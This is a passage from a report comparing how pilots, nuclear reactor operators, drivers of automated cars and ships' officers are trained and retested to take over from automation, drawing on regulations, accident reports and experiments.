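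The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) asked Asiana to change its automation policy to allow more manual flight, both in training and on ordinary flights. The advice is sensible, but the accident is weak evidence that simulator practice cannot maintain a skill. The pilot was new to the aircraft, so he may never have fully learned what he failed to do. The NTSB also blamed fatigue, poor supervision, and inadequate explanations of the autothrottle in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. The accident also happened during live practice, with a tired trainee learning a difficult approach with 291 passengers aboard, which is what people who prefer the simulator want to avoid.

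### What the FAA and EASA advise

The FAA's non-binding Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (2022), advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and potentially the entire flight. Pilots should also practise with different combinations of equipment, such as the flight director on and the autothrottle off, or everything off. The captain decides each time whether conditions are suitable, based on factors such as the weather, traffic, time of day and the crew's experience.

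The FAA advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand flying at night. It also opposes quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. This is a stricter standard than the FAA applied to its own simulator intervals, for which it cited no measurements of skill retention. A quota could lead a pilot who is short of hours at the end of the month to hand-fly in unsuitable conditions. But without any minimum, an airline can have a policy of encouraging hand flying while its pilots hardly ever do it.

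The FAA wants pilots to practise in both the aircraft and the simulator. It warns that many hand-flown simulator exercises are so familiar that they may reveal little about a pilot's skill at anything else. It suggests instead a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. This exercise includes the planning that went wrong at San Francisco.

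European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except for take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. In its safety bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, revised in June 2025, EASA encourages airlines to emphasise hand flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. EASA notes that the FAA suggests the possibility of extensive manual flight, but responds that airlines should first carefully assess the conditions in which pilots may practise, including the phase of flight, workload, altitude, weather, traffic and crew experience. Airlines should describe the permitted conditions in their manuals, then use recorded flight data to check whether hand flying is making flight paths less precise.

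The FAA and EASA both want pilots to fly by hand on suitable flights, but neither requires it. The FAA stresses the captain's judgement and worries about policies that are too restrictive, while EASA puts more weight on limits that the airline sets in advance. A captain can respond to the actual conditions, but tired captains judge their own fatigue poorly, so limits set in advance have some value.

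### How often pilots fly by hand

For either kind of practice to work well, airlines need to know how much their pilots fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, a 2016 audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, concluded that the FAA was "not well positioned" to determine this. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but admitted that no industry-wide analysis had confirmed the figure.

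The uncertainty about how much flying is automated matters a great deal. A crew that flies 900 hours a year with 90 percent automation has 90 hours of hand flying to share, which is far more practice than any recurrent training programme provides. If the true figure is 99 percent, the crew has only nine hours to share, and ordinary work provides very little practice.

The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, and one of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, where its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew.

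The auditors also could not assume that pilots were practising manual flying in the simulator. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots should spend on it, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in simulator training. A pilot who conducted checks for the FAA said that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the risk of making a mistake while someone was grading them.

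The auditors recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed and pointed to the exercises in its 2013 training rule. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew those exercises were enough. The FAA later funded MITRE's *SAFO Survey for Training*, in which MITRE asked airlines what they had done about a 2017 safety alert on manual flying. Such a survey can reveal changes in policy, but it cannot replace a count of the minutes pilots fly by hand.

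### A survey of airlines and a finding about rudder

At a conference in late 2025, Sunjoo Advani, president of International Development of Technology, presented a survey of airline training managers and chief pilots. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives the number of airlines as 22 in one place and 23 in another. Seventeen percent, which would be about four airlines, trained manual flying only in the simulator. All the European airlines said they used both the simulator and ordinary flights. Thirty percent of respondents admitted knowing little about how well their pilots could fly by hand.

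With so few airlines, one different answer would change a result by more than four percentage points. The respondents were also describing programmes they ran themselves. A few European airlines said their safety department monitored pilots' manual skills, and Advani questioned these answers because he thought the training department should do this.

Some respondents commented that pilots avoid hand flying because they fear that flight-data monitoring will flag them. Airlines use this monitoring to search flight recordings for deviations, such as a speed outside the normal limits. IATA's *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), based on a much larger survey answered by 5,650 pilots, also reported that pilots at some airlines avoided hand flying for fear of disciplinary measures. An instructor at Asiana had told the NTSB much the same, calling manual flying a "big scare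 for everybody".

This fear could defeat EASA's plan to monitor hand flying through flight data. Pilots usually fly less precisely than an autopilot, so more hand flying will produce more deviations even if nobody is in danger. If an airline treats each deviation as a fault, its pilots can protect themselves by leaving the autopilot on. The data will then show fewer deviations even though their skills are getting worse. IATA recommends that airlines monitor manual flying without punishing anyone and use the results to improve training.

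Apart from the survey, Advani also described an analysis of flight data from one large non-European airline. After disconnecting the autopilot on the approach, 25 to 30 percent of the pilots began using a significant amount of rudder. With both engines running, an airliner normally needs little rudder until just before landing, and repeated inputs can make it swing from side to side. The landings that followed were not necessarily bad, and the published account does not give the size of the inputs or any comparison with earlier years or other airlines. The analysis therefore shows poor technique at one airline, but it cannot show that the pilots had lost a skill or that more hand flying would restore it.

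### What each kind of practice can maintain

The best argument for live practice is its frequency. A short-haul pilot who hand-flies one approach a week without the flight director flies about 100 that way in two years. The American rules guarantee only one hand-flown arrival in the simulator over the same period. Live practice also comes in small, regular amounts, which is how the nurses in the CPR trial retained their skill best, and it uses no simulator time.

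Nobody appears to have tested the effect of hand-flying in service by randomly assigning pilots to do more or less of it. The German and British studies found that pilots with more recent practice flew more accurately, while the American 747 experiment found no significant link. The kind of practice may matter too. According to the Inspector General's auditors, 80 percent of Gillen's pilots said they typically hand-flew below 10,000 feet, yet they fell short of the licence standard without the flight director, perhaps because they usually kept it on when hand-flying.

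Real flights also include changing winds, other traffic, radio calls and fatigue. Advani called simulators "very forgiving" and argued that pilots build confidence mainly in the air. A pilot who is afraid to disconnect the autopilot may leave it on too long when it is doing the wrong thing, so confidence has some safety value, although it does not prove ability.

The main objection to practising on ordinary flights is the risk to passengers. Crews can reduce this risk by choosing quiet conditions and, as IATA recommends, agreeing beforehand when they will switch the automation back on. But pilots who hand-fly only when rested, in good weather and light traffic, get little practice at flying by hand while overloaded, as they may have to in an emergency.

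In the simulator, an instructor can fail an engine, display a false airspeed or stall the aircraft without endangering anyone, then stop and repeat the exercise. An airline can also make sure every pilot practises every task on a list, whatever the weather on their flights. The table compares what each kind of practice can realistically maintain.

| Skill | Ordinary flights | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
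| Precise control of path and speed, including trim and thrust | Yes, if pilots regularly switch off the aids | Can restore it, but sessions may be too far apart to keep it sharp |
| Planning a descent and judging it by eye | Yes | Yes, if the exercise starts far enough out |
| Following what the automation is doing | Yes, on every flight | Yes, including unusual modes |
| Navigating without the flight management computer | Partly, with the computer as a backup | Yes |
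| Recovering from a stall or upset | No | Yes, within the limits of the flight model |
| Flying with a failed engine, damaged controls or false instruments | No | Yes |
| Recognising an unannounced failure | Only if one happens | Yes, if the instructor varies the failures |

A few simulator sessions a year are therefore probably not enough to keep hand flying precise, especially if they are full of other exercises. Short-haul pilots can get the extra practice they need on ordinary flights. Long-haul pilots make only a few landings a month, and on the longest flights a larger crew has to share them. The FAA asks airlines to ensure that these pilots also get regular time at the controls, but they will still need more hand flying in the simulator than short-haul pilots.

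Live practice cannot prepare a pilot for the emergencies in the lower half of the table, or for losing the autopilot at cruising altitude. Above 29,000 feet, aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above or below each other, and airlines require the autopilot to hold altitude. Pilots can therefore learn to hand-fly at these altitudes only in the simulator, but IATA's survey found that they seldom trained for high-altitude cruise there.

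## Nuclear control rooms: annual and two-year practice on a replica

Reactor operators depend on simulators even more than pilots do. No owner will drain coolant from a working reactor for practice, and even an ordinary shutdown stops the plant earning money. American operators therefore train on a plant-referenced simulator, a copy of their own control room driven by a computer model of their reactor. Plants typically rotate five or six crews, and each crew spends about one week in every five or six in training. Under American and European rules, most airline pilots go to a simulator only once or twice a year.

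The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactor operators, built much of this system after an accident that the crew misunderstood partly because of their training.

### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. A relief valve opened to let out excess pressure, as intended, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

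About two minutes later, pumps automatically began to inject emergency cooling water. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the pressure of the coolant. They had been trained not to let this tank fill completely, because pressure then becomes hard to control, so they cut back the emergency cooling. But the level was rising because coolant was boiling elsewhere in the system and pushing water into the tank, while the reactor was running short of coolant. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a second valve and stopped the leak, and about half of the core melted.

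The automation had responded correctly, and the operators overrode it. Practising the same exercises more often would probably have strengthened the habit that misled them. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that their training had included too little on serious accidents. They had practised on the reactor manufacturer's simulator, which could not reproduce the combination they faced that morning, a rising pressuriser level with falling pressure. This combination could have been foreseen, because eighteen months earlier a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling.

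Exactly a year after the accident, Harold Denton of the NRC sent plant owners a list of exercises for their operators to repeat, some every year and the rest every two years. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress directed the NRC to set requirements for simulator training and for keeping operators qualified. The NRC overhauled its operator rules in 1987, and the current rules contain much the same list as Denton's.

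### One operator's two-year cycle

The NRC calls recurrent training and its tests "requalification". Each programme may last at most 24 months, and the next must follow promptly. The table gives the minimum for one operator, based on the rules in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, and assumes that every item on the list applies to the plant.

| Requirement | Minimum in 24 months |
|---|---|
| Items A to L on the list (12 items) | each twice |
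| Items M to AA on the list (15 items) | each once |
| Operating test | two |
| Written examination | one |
| Shifts on duty | 56 shifts of 8 hours or 40 of 12 hours, in equal quarterly minimums |

Operators can complete the 39 performances on the list in fewer than 39 sessions, because one simulated accident can cover several items. The yearly items include ordinary tasks, such as starting up and shutting down the reactor, which operators need to practise because many reactors run for 18 months or more between refuelling shutdowns. The other yearly items are major emergencies, including the loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater.

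Loss of coolant is item G. In a typical exercise, a pipe breaks, and the operator confirms that the reactor has shut down and that the emergency pumps have started. The crew then follows written procedures to find out where the water is going and whether they can safely reduce the cooling. The rule lists variants including large and small leaks, leaks inside and outside the containment building, and the response of coolant that has begun to boil, which the crew at Three Mile Island failed to recognise.

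Item W is a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or slows down. For example, if a faulty sensor reads too low, the control system can start withdrawing control rods to warm the coolant, which raises the reactor's power. The operator has to notice that the rods should not be moving, switch them to manual control, stop them and check the faulty reading against other instruments. A separate protection system should shut the reactor down if power rises too far.

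The rod fault exercise is much closer to a takeover than the large pipe break, because the operator has to take control from a system that is still running. After a large pipe break, the automatic systems respond first and the operator checks their response. Yet operators have to practise the rod fault (item W) only every two years. The same interval applies to item X, a malfunction of the system that controls coolant pressure and volume.

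The gaps between practices can be longer than "yearly" and "two-yearly" suggest. If a plant counts by calendar year, an operator could practise a loss of coolant in January of one year and December of the next, 23 months apart. An operator who practises the rod fault in the first month of one two-year programme and the last month of the next would go 47 months without it. Frequent training weeks do not prevent this, because each week can cover only part of the list.

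Supervisors may get even less practice with the controls, because senior operators get credit for exercises they direct while someone else works the controls. Directing matches their normal job but does little to maintain the manual and panel skills they would need if they had to step in.

### Why some items are yearly

The regulation gives no reason for this division. Most of the yearly emergencies involve losing something the whole plant depends on, while many of the two-yearly ones start with a single faulty component. The emergencies therefore seem to be ranked by consequence, although a break in a main steam line is serious and need be practised only every two years. A reactor trip (a rapid automatic or manual shutdown) is also on the two-year list, but this hardly matters because one occurs in most of the other emergency exercises.

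How serious an event is does not determine how fast operators forget the response to it, and neither do the FAA's reasons for its simulator intervals. By the interval formula, if operators start at the same level and must stay above the same minimum, skill at the items practised every two years has to last twice as long as skill at the yearly ones, and there is no obvious reason why it should. A crew may forget how to respond to a failed sensor just as quickly as how to respond to a pipe break, and the sensor failure may be harder to recognise.

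### Replacing the list with an analysis of the job

A plant may replace the prescribed lectures, exercises and evaluations with a programme based on a systems approach to training, if the NRC approves it. The 24-month limit, the written examination and the annual operating test still apply.

The owner bases the training on an analysis of the operator's job and later revises the training, much as an American airline does in an Advanced Qualification Program. Analysts commonly ask experienced operators to rate each task for difficulty, importance and frequency. Tasks that are difficult, important and rare go into recurrent training, which may not be needed for tasks that operators perform on every shift.

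This is better than giving every plant the same list, because a plant can practise the rod fault four times a year if its operators find it hard. But the ratings are opinions about tasks, not measurements of forgetting, so two plants with the same reactor could set different intervals just because their raters disagree. Revising the programme can correct this only if instructors record how crews perform on their first attempt, as American airlines do with the "first look".

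### Seven shifts a quarter

To stay active, reactor operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who worked the minimum in the first days of January and again in the last days of June would meet this requirement despite an absence of more than five months.

An operator who misses the minimum must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a complete tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, before resuming the job. The requirement makes sense as a way to maintain what Bainbridge called the operator's running picture of the process. After three months away, an operator may not know which pump is out of service or which valve has started to stick, and would not learn this in a simulator.

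Routine shifts do much less to maintain emergency skills. An operator may work for years without seeing a loss of coolant, and the 40 supervised hours need not include a simulated emergency, whereas a pilot whose recent landing experience has lapsed must handle a simulated engine failure on take-off. The reactor operator must still be up to date with requalification, which complements the shift requirement, but completing the shifts is no evidence that an operator could manage an accident.

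### Testing the replica

Before 1987, the NRC did not regard simulator experience as necessarily equivalent to experience at a plant, according to a 2001 notice in the Federal Register. Few plants then had their own simulator. The 1987 rule required every operating test to include a simulator as well as a walk through the plant, and every licensed power plant eventually acquired its own replica.

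To obtain a licence, new operators also had to make five significant changes to the reactivity or power of the real reactor. In 2001 the NRC allowed them to do this on the simulator instead, citing improved technology and 14 years of successful experience with simulators. That experience is good evidence that simulators can prepare people for normal operation, but weaker evidence that they can prepare people for accidents, since American operators had faced so few.

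The NRC's *§ 55.46 Simulation facilities* requires these replicas, which it calls plant-referenced simulators, to respond as the plant would be expected to, both in normal operation and in the accidents they were designed to reproduce. They must also be able to run every applicable event on the list from A to AA. A plant that replaces the list with its own programme therefore still needs a simulator that can run those events.

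If trainees use the simulator for their five reactivity changes, its model must also match the reactor's most recent load of fuel, because a reactor responds somewhat differently after each refuelling. Crews must be able to complete these exercises by following the real procedures, without the instructor having to skip a step or explain away an odd reading.

Owners must test the simulator throughout its life, correct the faults they find and keep the results for four years. Until 2001 they also had to send the NRC a report every four years. The NRC dropped this requirement because it found the reports of minimal value, and its inspectors can now look at uncorrected failures when they visit. If a simulator does not reproduce the plant's expected behaviour, the owner may not use it for operating tests or requalification until it does.

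The details come from ANSI/ANS-3.5, an industry standard for nuclear training simulators. Under the 1985 edition, owners tested the models of individual systems and the simulator's training functions one by one. The 1998 edition moved towards scenario-based testing, in which testers run a whole exercise and check that the simulator behaves correctly throughout. This is closer to what the crew will experience and may reveal a fault that appears only when two systems interact. However, crews do not always do what the scenario's author expects, and any path that neither the author nor the testers thought of goes untested.

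The NRC defines a performance test as a comparison of the simulator with "actual or predicted" plant performance. Testers can compare a simulated turbine trip with recordings of a real one, but they have no recording of a large pipe break at their own plant, so they must compare that simulation with another calculation. Flight simulators have the same problem with deep stalls. If a model omits something, the training can omit it too, as happened with the simulator used by the Three Mile Island operators.

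### How crews perform in difficult emergencies

Much of the research on control-room crews concerns whether they can diagnose an accident, not how long they retain the ability. Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Peter Lewis filmed crews on the training simulators of two American plants for a study that the NRC published in 1994. Up to 11 crews from each plant handled two emergencies, for a total of 38 runs. In one, coolant leaked into a connected system outside the containment building, and in the other, the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat.

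The crews had detailed written procedures, but these did not cover every aspect of the events. Where the procedures fell short, crews worked out for themselves what was happening and planned a response. A programme that tests only whether operators can follow procedures would therefore miss part of the skill. The study was observational, so it cannot show which kind of training produced the better crews.

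A later experiment at the Halden research simulator in Norway varied the difficulty of the diagnosis. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each faced two versions of a steam generator tube rupture, in which radioactive coolant leaks into the steam system. They had to identify the damaged steam generator and isolate it. In the simple version, radiation readings indicated which one was damaged. All but one crew finished within the 20-minute limit, and the remaining crew took about 21 minutes.

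In the complex version, a steam line broke first and the helpful radiation readings were missing. Seven of the 14 crews took longer than a 25-minute limit, and the slowest took about 45 minutes. The same crews performed both versions, so differences in skill or in time since their last training cannot easily explain the result. They worked in a computerised control room that differed from their own, which may have slowed them in both versions. Casner and his colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave Boeing 747 pilots familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms.

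Neither study varied how long the crews had gone without practice, so neither provides evidence for or against practising some events every year and others every two years. Frank and Kluge's waste-water experiment measured retention, but only in students and over short breaks.

American plants could do better, because they must keep each operator's examinations, answers and evaluations until the operator's six-year licence is renewed. If instructors also scored the first attempt at each exercise, analysts could compare operators who had last practised it 6, 12 and 24 months earlier. A single plant has too few crews for a reliable answer, so several would have to agree on how to score the exercises and pool their results. They would also have to vary the exercises enough that one crew could not tell the next what to expect.

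### The rules under revision in 2026

In 2026 the NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under Executive Order 14300, which directs it to speed up the licensing of nuclear technology. Operator training is a small part of this work.

On 15 April the agency published DG-1384, a draft guide that endorses the 2018 edition of ANSI/ANS-3.5, and took comments until 15 May. Plants would generally not have to adopt the guide's positions even after the NRC issued it in final form, according to PRIA's summary of the notice, *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* (2026). The guide covers how owners show that a simulator is good enough and does not change how often operators use it.

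The revision of Part 55, which contains the requalification rules, may be more important. It is not in the large licensing package that the NRC announced in July. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes 17 main provisions of that package, none of them about operator requalification. The NRC's February slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), list the Part 55 revision under a different rule, on "regulatory enhancements" for licensing, decommissioning and oversight.

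The NRC proposed a rule matching that description in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that it would apply to existing plants as well as new ones and add flexibility in licensing control-room staff. That flexibility could cover anything from paperwork to test intervals. The NRC allowed 30 days for comments after formal publication. The proposal was not yet law at the end of October, when the agency finalised a separate rule on using data from government demonstration reactors. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reports that this separate rule was the first major change to the NRC's reactor regulations under the executive order.

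Part 53, by contrast, took effect on 29 April 2026. These new rules for advanced reactors stem from a 2019 law. They create a category of "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose designers must show that the plant can meet its safety criteria in an accident without relying on human action. Operators of these plants work under a general licence instead of individual licences from the NRC. The table compares their training rules, set out in eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, with the older rules for power reactors.

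| | Part 55 | Part 53, self-reliant-mitigation plants |
|---|---|---|
| Training cycle | at most 24 months | no fixed length |
| Requalification test | operating test every year, plus a written examination | at an interval the owner proposes and the NRC approves |
| Emergency exercises | fixed list, or a systems approach to training | systems approach to training |
| Staying familiar with the job | minimum number of shifts each quarter | the owner's own proficiency programme |
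| After a failed test | the NRC may require more training before the operator returns | the owner must remove the operator from duty until any necessary retraining is complete and a retest passed |

The new rule is less strict than the old one about timing but stricter about failure. It keeps much of the old standard for simulators, including testing throughout the simulator's life and a model that matches the reactor's fuel. Operators must practise either on such a simulator or on the plant's own controls.

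### Does a self-reliant plant need less practice?

The case for lighter rules is that if nobody has to act during an accident, operators can lose much more of their emergency skill before the loss becomes dangerous. Their remaining work is mostly tasks they do regularly, such as monitoring, maintenance and planned changes of power, so they keep many of their skills by doing the job. Rehearsing the accidents of a large water-cooled reactor would waste their time, and some of those accidents could not happen in their plant.

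Bainbridge's distinction between fast and slow failures supports this argument, because operators have time to consult the procedures and call for help if their reactor can safely remain unattended for days after a fault. Yearly testing would also be expensive for a small plant, which produces little electricity over which to spread the cost.

The main weakness of this case is that a safety analysis covers only the accidents that analysts have thought of. Operators may have to deal with the others, with little practice at intervening because the design was supposed to make it unnecessary. Bainbridge warned of this when she wrote that the most reliable automation may need the greatest spending on training. Operators can also do harm by intervening when the plant needs no help. The emergency cooling at Three Mile Island was working until the operators reduced it, so operators of plants designed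 to need no intervention still need to practise recognising when to leave the automation alone. Designers can block harmful actions only if they foresee them.

There is also a conflict of interest. The owner who proposes the test interval saves money if it is long, and the NRC, which has to approve it, is under orders to license reactors faster. In a September 2026 letter, members of Congress questioned whether the agency had adequately assessed the combined safety effects of its 27 rule changes (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Their main concern was radiation protection, but the worry that many small relaxations could add up also applies to operator training.

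Part 53 is too new for any plant to have years of test results under it, so the first owners will have to choose an interval without them. The existing yearly test is a sensible starting point, though nobody derived it from data on this kind of plant. The NRC could require an unbriefed exercise at the start of each test and allow a longer interval once results had held steady for several rounds. For an owner that expects to run many identical reactors, a few years of yearly tests at the first ones would be worthwhile because it could use the evidence at all the rest.

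## Cars, ships and AI systems: takeover duties with less prescribed practice

Airlines and nuclear plants can send their operators back to a simulator, but most people who supervise automation have no organisation to recall them for training. Someone who buys a car that drives itself on the motorway may learn about handing over control only from the owner's manual, if at all.

Engineers grade driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, drivers may look away and do something else, but must take over when the car signals them to. Most of the research on training drivers concerns these two levels.

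### Forty-eight new drivers

The most direct test of takeover training at level 3 comes from China. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, trained 48 new drivers who had never used driver assistance, in three groups of 16. The baseline group learned only how to operate the system. Another group also discussed real crashes, the system's limits and the driver's legal responsibility. The practice group had the same lessons, then learned a takeover routine of dropping the other task, scanning the road and mirrors, disengaging the automation and choosing a manoeuvre. They rehearsed it four times in a simulator, with feedback after each attempt.

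In the test, each driver did sums or a memory task on a screen while the simulated car drove itself. Four times, a voice warned of roadworks or fog ahead and gave them 6 or 10 seconds to take over. Both groups that had the extra lessons took over about 0.8 seconds sooner than the baseline group, and a car at 100 km/h covers more than 20 metres in that time.

Hands-on practice did not make drivers quicker than the lessons alone. The practice group stayed closer to the middle of the lane than the baseline group, by 11 centimetres on average, and reported a lower workload than either of the other groups. The lane-keeping result only just reached statistical significance, and the practice group was not significantly better than the lessons-only group.

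The trained drivers probably reacted sooner partly because they were already watching the road. Before the warnings, the practice group spent about 23 percentage points less of their time looking at the task screen than the baseline group, and completed fewer tasks. Watching the road makes a takeover safer, but the attraction of a level 3 car is that the driver is allowed to stop watching. If people become less careful as they get used to the car, much of the benefit of practice could disappear.

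### Check, assess, take over

In Britain, the RAC Foundation, a motoring charity, worked with the University of Nottingham on a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". Drivers check themselves, the mirrors, the blind spot and any hazards, then assess the road and their next step before taking the controls. Shaw, Large and Burnett tested the routine on 24 drivers in a simulator (*Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, 2020). Half learned CHAT from a narrated slide presentation, and half read a user manual modelled on a real car's.

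After about ten minutes of automated driving, the car gave drivers 60 seconds' notice that they would have to take over. Drivers trained in CHAT stopped what they were doing after about 9 seconds on average, compared with more than 32 seconds for those who had read the manual. They made 47 mirror checks over the automated drive and the handover, compared with 17. Ten of the 11 CHAT drivers with usable data noticed a car following dangerously close behind, compared with three of the drivers who had read the manual.

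Drivers who took the course unsurprisingly checked their mirrors more, since it told them to, but noticing the car behind still matters for safety. Once they were driving, the two groups controlled the car equally well, as expected, because Shaw and colleagues had not taught any steering or braking technique. The experiment tested a planned handover with a minute's notice, not a sudden failure.

### Recognising the system's limits

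At level 2, the car can fail to detect a stationary vehicle or can follow faded lane markings into a closed lane, and the driver has to notice the danger without a warning.

Training drivers to take over from automation has produced very different results. *Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails* (Roberts and Ebadi, 2020) compared three kinds of preparation in 36 young drivers. One group worked through 14 road scenes on a computer and decided in each whether to take over. After a wrong answer, the program explained the mistake and let them try again. Another group read the relevant parts of an owner's manual and took a quiz. The last group learned about unrelated features, such as parking sensors.

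In the simulator drive that followed, the computer-trained drivers took over in time in 92 percent of the cases that required it. The rate was 27 percent for drivers who had read the manual and 24 percent for those who had learned about parking sensors instead. Reading about a system's limits evidently did little to help people recognise them. But the test used the same kinds of hazard as the training, including a sharp curve, roadworks and an oversized lorry, so it did not establish whether the drivers would recognise new kinds.

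The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, published a less encouraging study, *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025). The researchers ran two experiments with 60 drivers each. The first compared a basic video course with two extended versions, one covering overtrust and distraction and the other giving feedback on quiz answers. The second compared videos with lessons in a real car on a test track, and also compared watching a demonstration with active practice.

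Every kind of training improved drivers' knowledge, but none led to significantly better decisions than the others about when to switch the automation off. In the second experiment, drivers made the right decision about 69 percent of the time. In heavy traffic, 90 percent switched off the adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Only 17 percent switched off the lane-keeping system when a vehicle in front hid the lane markings. Twelve of the 28 collisions in 540 trials happened on a sharp curve where drivers had apparently expected the cruise control to slow the car.

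Neither experiment included an untrained group, so the training may have improved everyone's decisions equally. This makes the result easier to reconcile with that of Roberts and Ebadi, who found the biggest difference between people who had practised decisions and people who had not. The definition of a right decision matters too. In the first AAA experiment, the simulated systems kept working in fog and tunnels where real ones might fail, and some drivers said they had left the automation on because they saw nothing wrong with it. Real drivers may reason the same way, and every uneventful trip through fog would make them more confident.

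### How long the training lasts

None of these experiments retested drivers' takeovers weeks or months later. The closest is *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a study of 36 middle-aged and older drivers. Groups of 12 learned about cruise control and lane keeping from owners' manuals, a tablet course or a driving simulator. When they returned within a week, their quiz scores had hardly fallen. But they took the second quiz straight after driving a real car with both systems for about 37 minutes, which may have refreshed their memory. The researchers did not test takeover skill on either occasion.

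Ordinary use does not reliably replace training. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey found in *Longer-term exposure vs training* that some drivers understood adaptive cruise control better after six months with it, but not as well as people who had received a short, thorough introduction. The range of situations drivers meet seems to matter more than the time they spend. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in mental models of ADAS in relation to quantity and quality*, drivers with enhanced exposure to the system understood it as well after one session as the others did after four. Better understanding may not be enough, because drivers' knowledge scores in the six-month study did not predict how they responded to difficult situations in a simulator.

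Drivers' attention can decline even as their control improves. In an earlier Nottingham experiment, drivers commuted for a week in a simulated level 3 car. By the end of the week they steered more steadily after taking over, but made less effort beforehand to check what was happening around them. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a study of ten drivers who used a partially automated Volvo on real roads. After a month they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. Refresher training may therefore need to correct drivers' inattentive habits as much as restore their forgotten skills.

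Drivers' underlying skill may also fade. PACTS (2023), a British road safety body, argued that frequent use of self-driving systems could weaken car control, hazard detection and visual scanning. This is plausible but still a prediction. Most people with such a car still drive it themselves in towns and on minor roads, so they get far more manual practice than a long-haul pilot. They would lose much of that practice if the automation worked everywhere.

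### Rules for private drivers, test drivers and remote operators

Wang and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for training people to use driving automation, though they list some official guidance. In 2025 the Chinese public security ministry told carmakers to train users of level 2 and level 3 systems. American licensing authorities recommend adding automation to driver education, and the British transport department has suggested demonstrations at the point of sale, online courses and lessons in the car. None of these measures, as Wang and colleagues describe them, includes a refresher interval.

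The law mostly regulates the car rather than the driver's practice. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires the system to check that the driver is available. If the driver ignores a transition demand, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins to stop the car, except in an emergency. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" and protects that person from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The protection ends when the time allowed for a transition runs out, but the Act does not require the user to practise transitions.

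Test drivers, also called safety drivers, supervise prototypes on public roads. The rules California adopted in 2018 required companies to teach these drivers what the system could and could not do, and to train them in defensive driving, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations. For cars with nobody inside, the company had to certify that its remote operators had enough training for their duties and held the right class of licence. The rules left the length of the training to the company and set no date for repeating it. In 2025 the state proposed more detailed requirements for remote staff.

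Training did not prevent the best-known accident involving a safety driver. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The driver, who had completed Uber's training, was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. A second person in the car might have prevented this lapse, whereas another session on emergency braking would not have, but Uber had stopped using two-person crews some months before.

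Remote operators may work as drivers or assistants. A remote driver takes over fully, steering the car over a data link despite delays in the picture and the controls. A remote assistant responds to requests from the car, for example by confirming that a lane is closed, while the car continues to control itself. The assistant needs good judgement more than steering practice, but must understand an unfamiliar scene within seconds, and possibly several in a row.

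### Five years between refreshers at sea

Ships' officers have used autopilots for a century. Their training follows the international convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW), while a separate safety convention (SOLAS) requires drills on board. Some offshore vessels use dynamic positioning (DP), in which a computer runs the thrusters to hold the ship in place against wind and current. The Nautical Institute, a professional body, runs the best-known certification scheme for DP operators. The table shows the main intervals.

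| Requirement | Interval | What the seafarer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's certificate (STCW) | 5 years | usually 12 months at sea in the past 5 years, or 3 months in the past 6; alternatives include a test or an approved course |
| Survival and firefighting (STCW) | 5 years | provide evidence of continued competence, partly through practice on board |
| Crowd and crisis management on passenger ships (STCW) | 5 years | take a refresher or provide evidence of competence |
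| DP operator's certificate (Nautical Institute) | 5 years | usually 150 days of DP work; alternatives include a revalidation course |
| Emergency steering drill (SOLAS) | 3 months | steer from the compartment that houses the steering gear |

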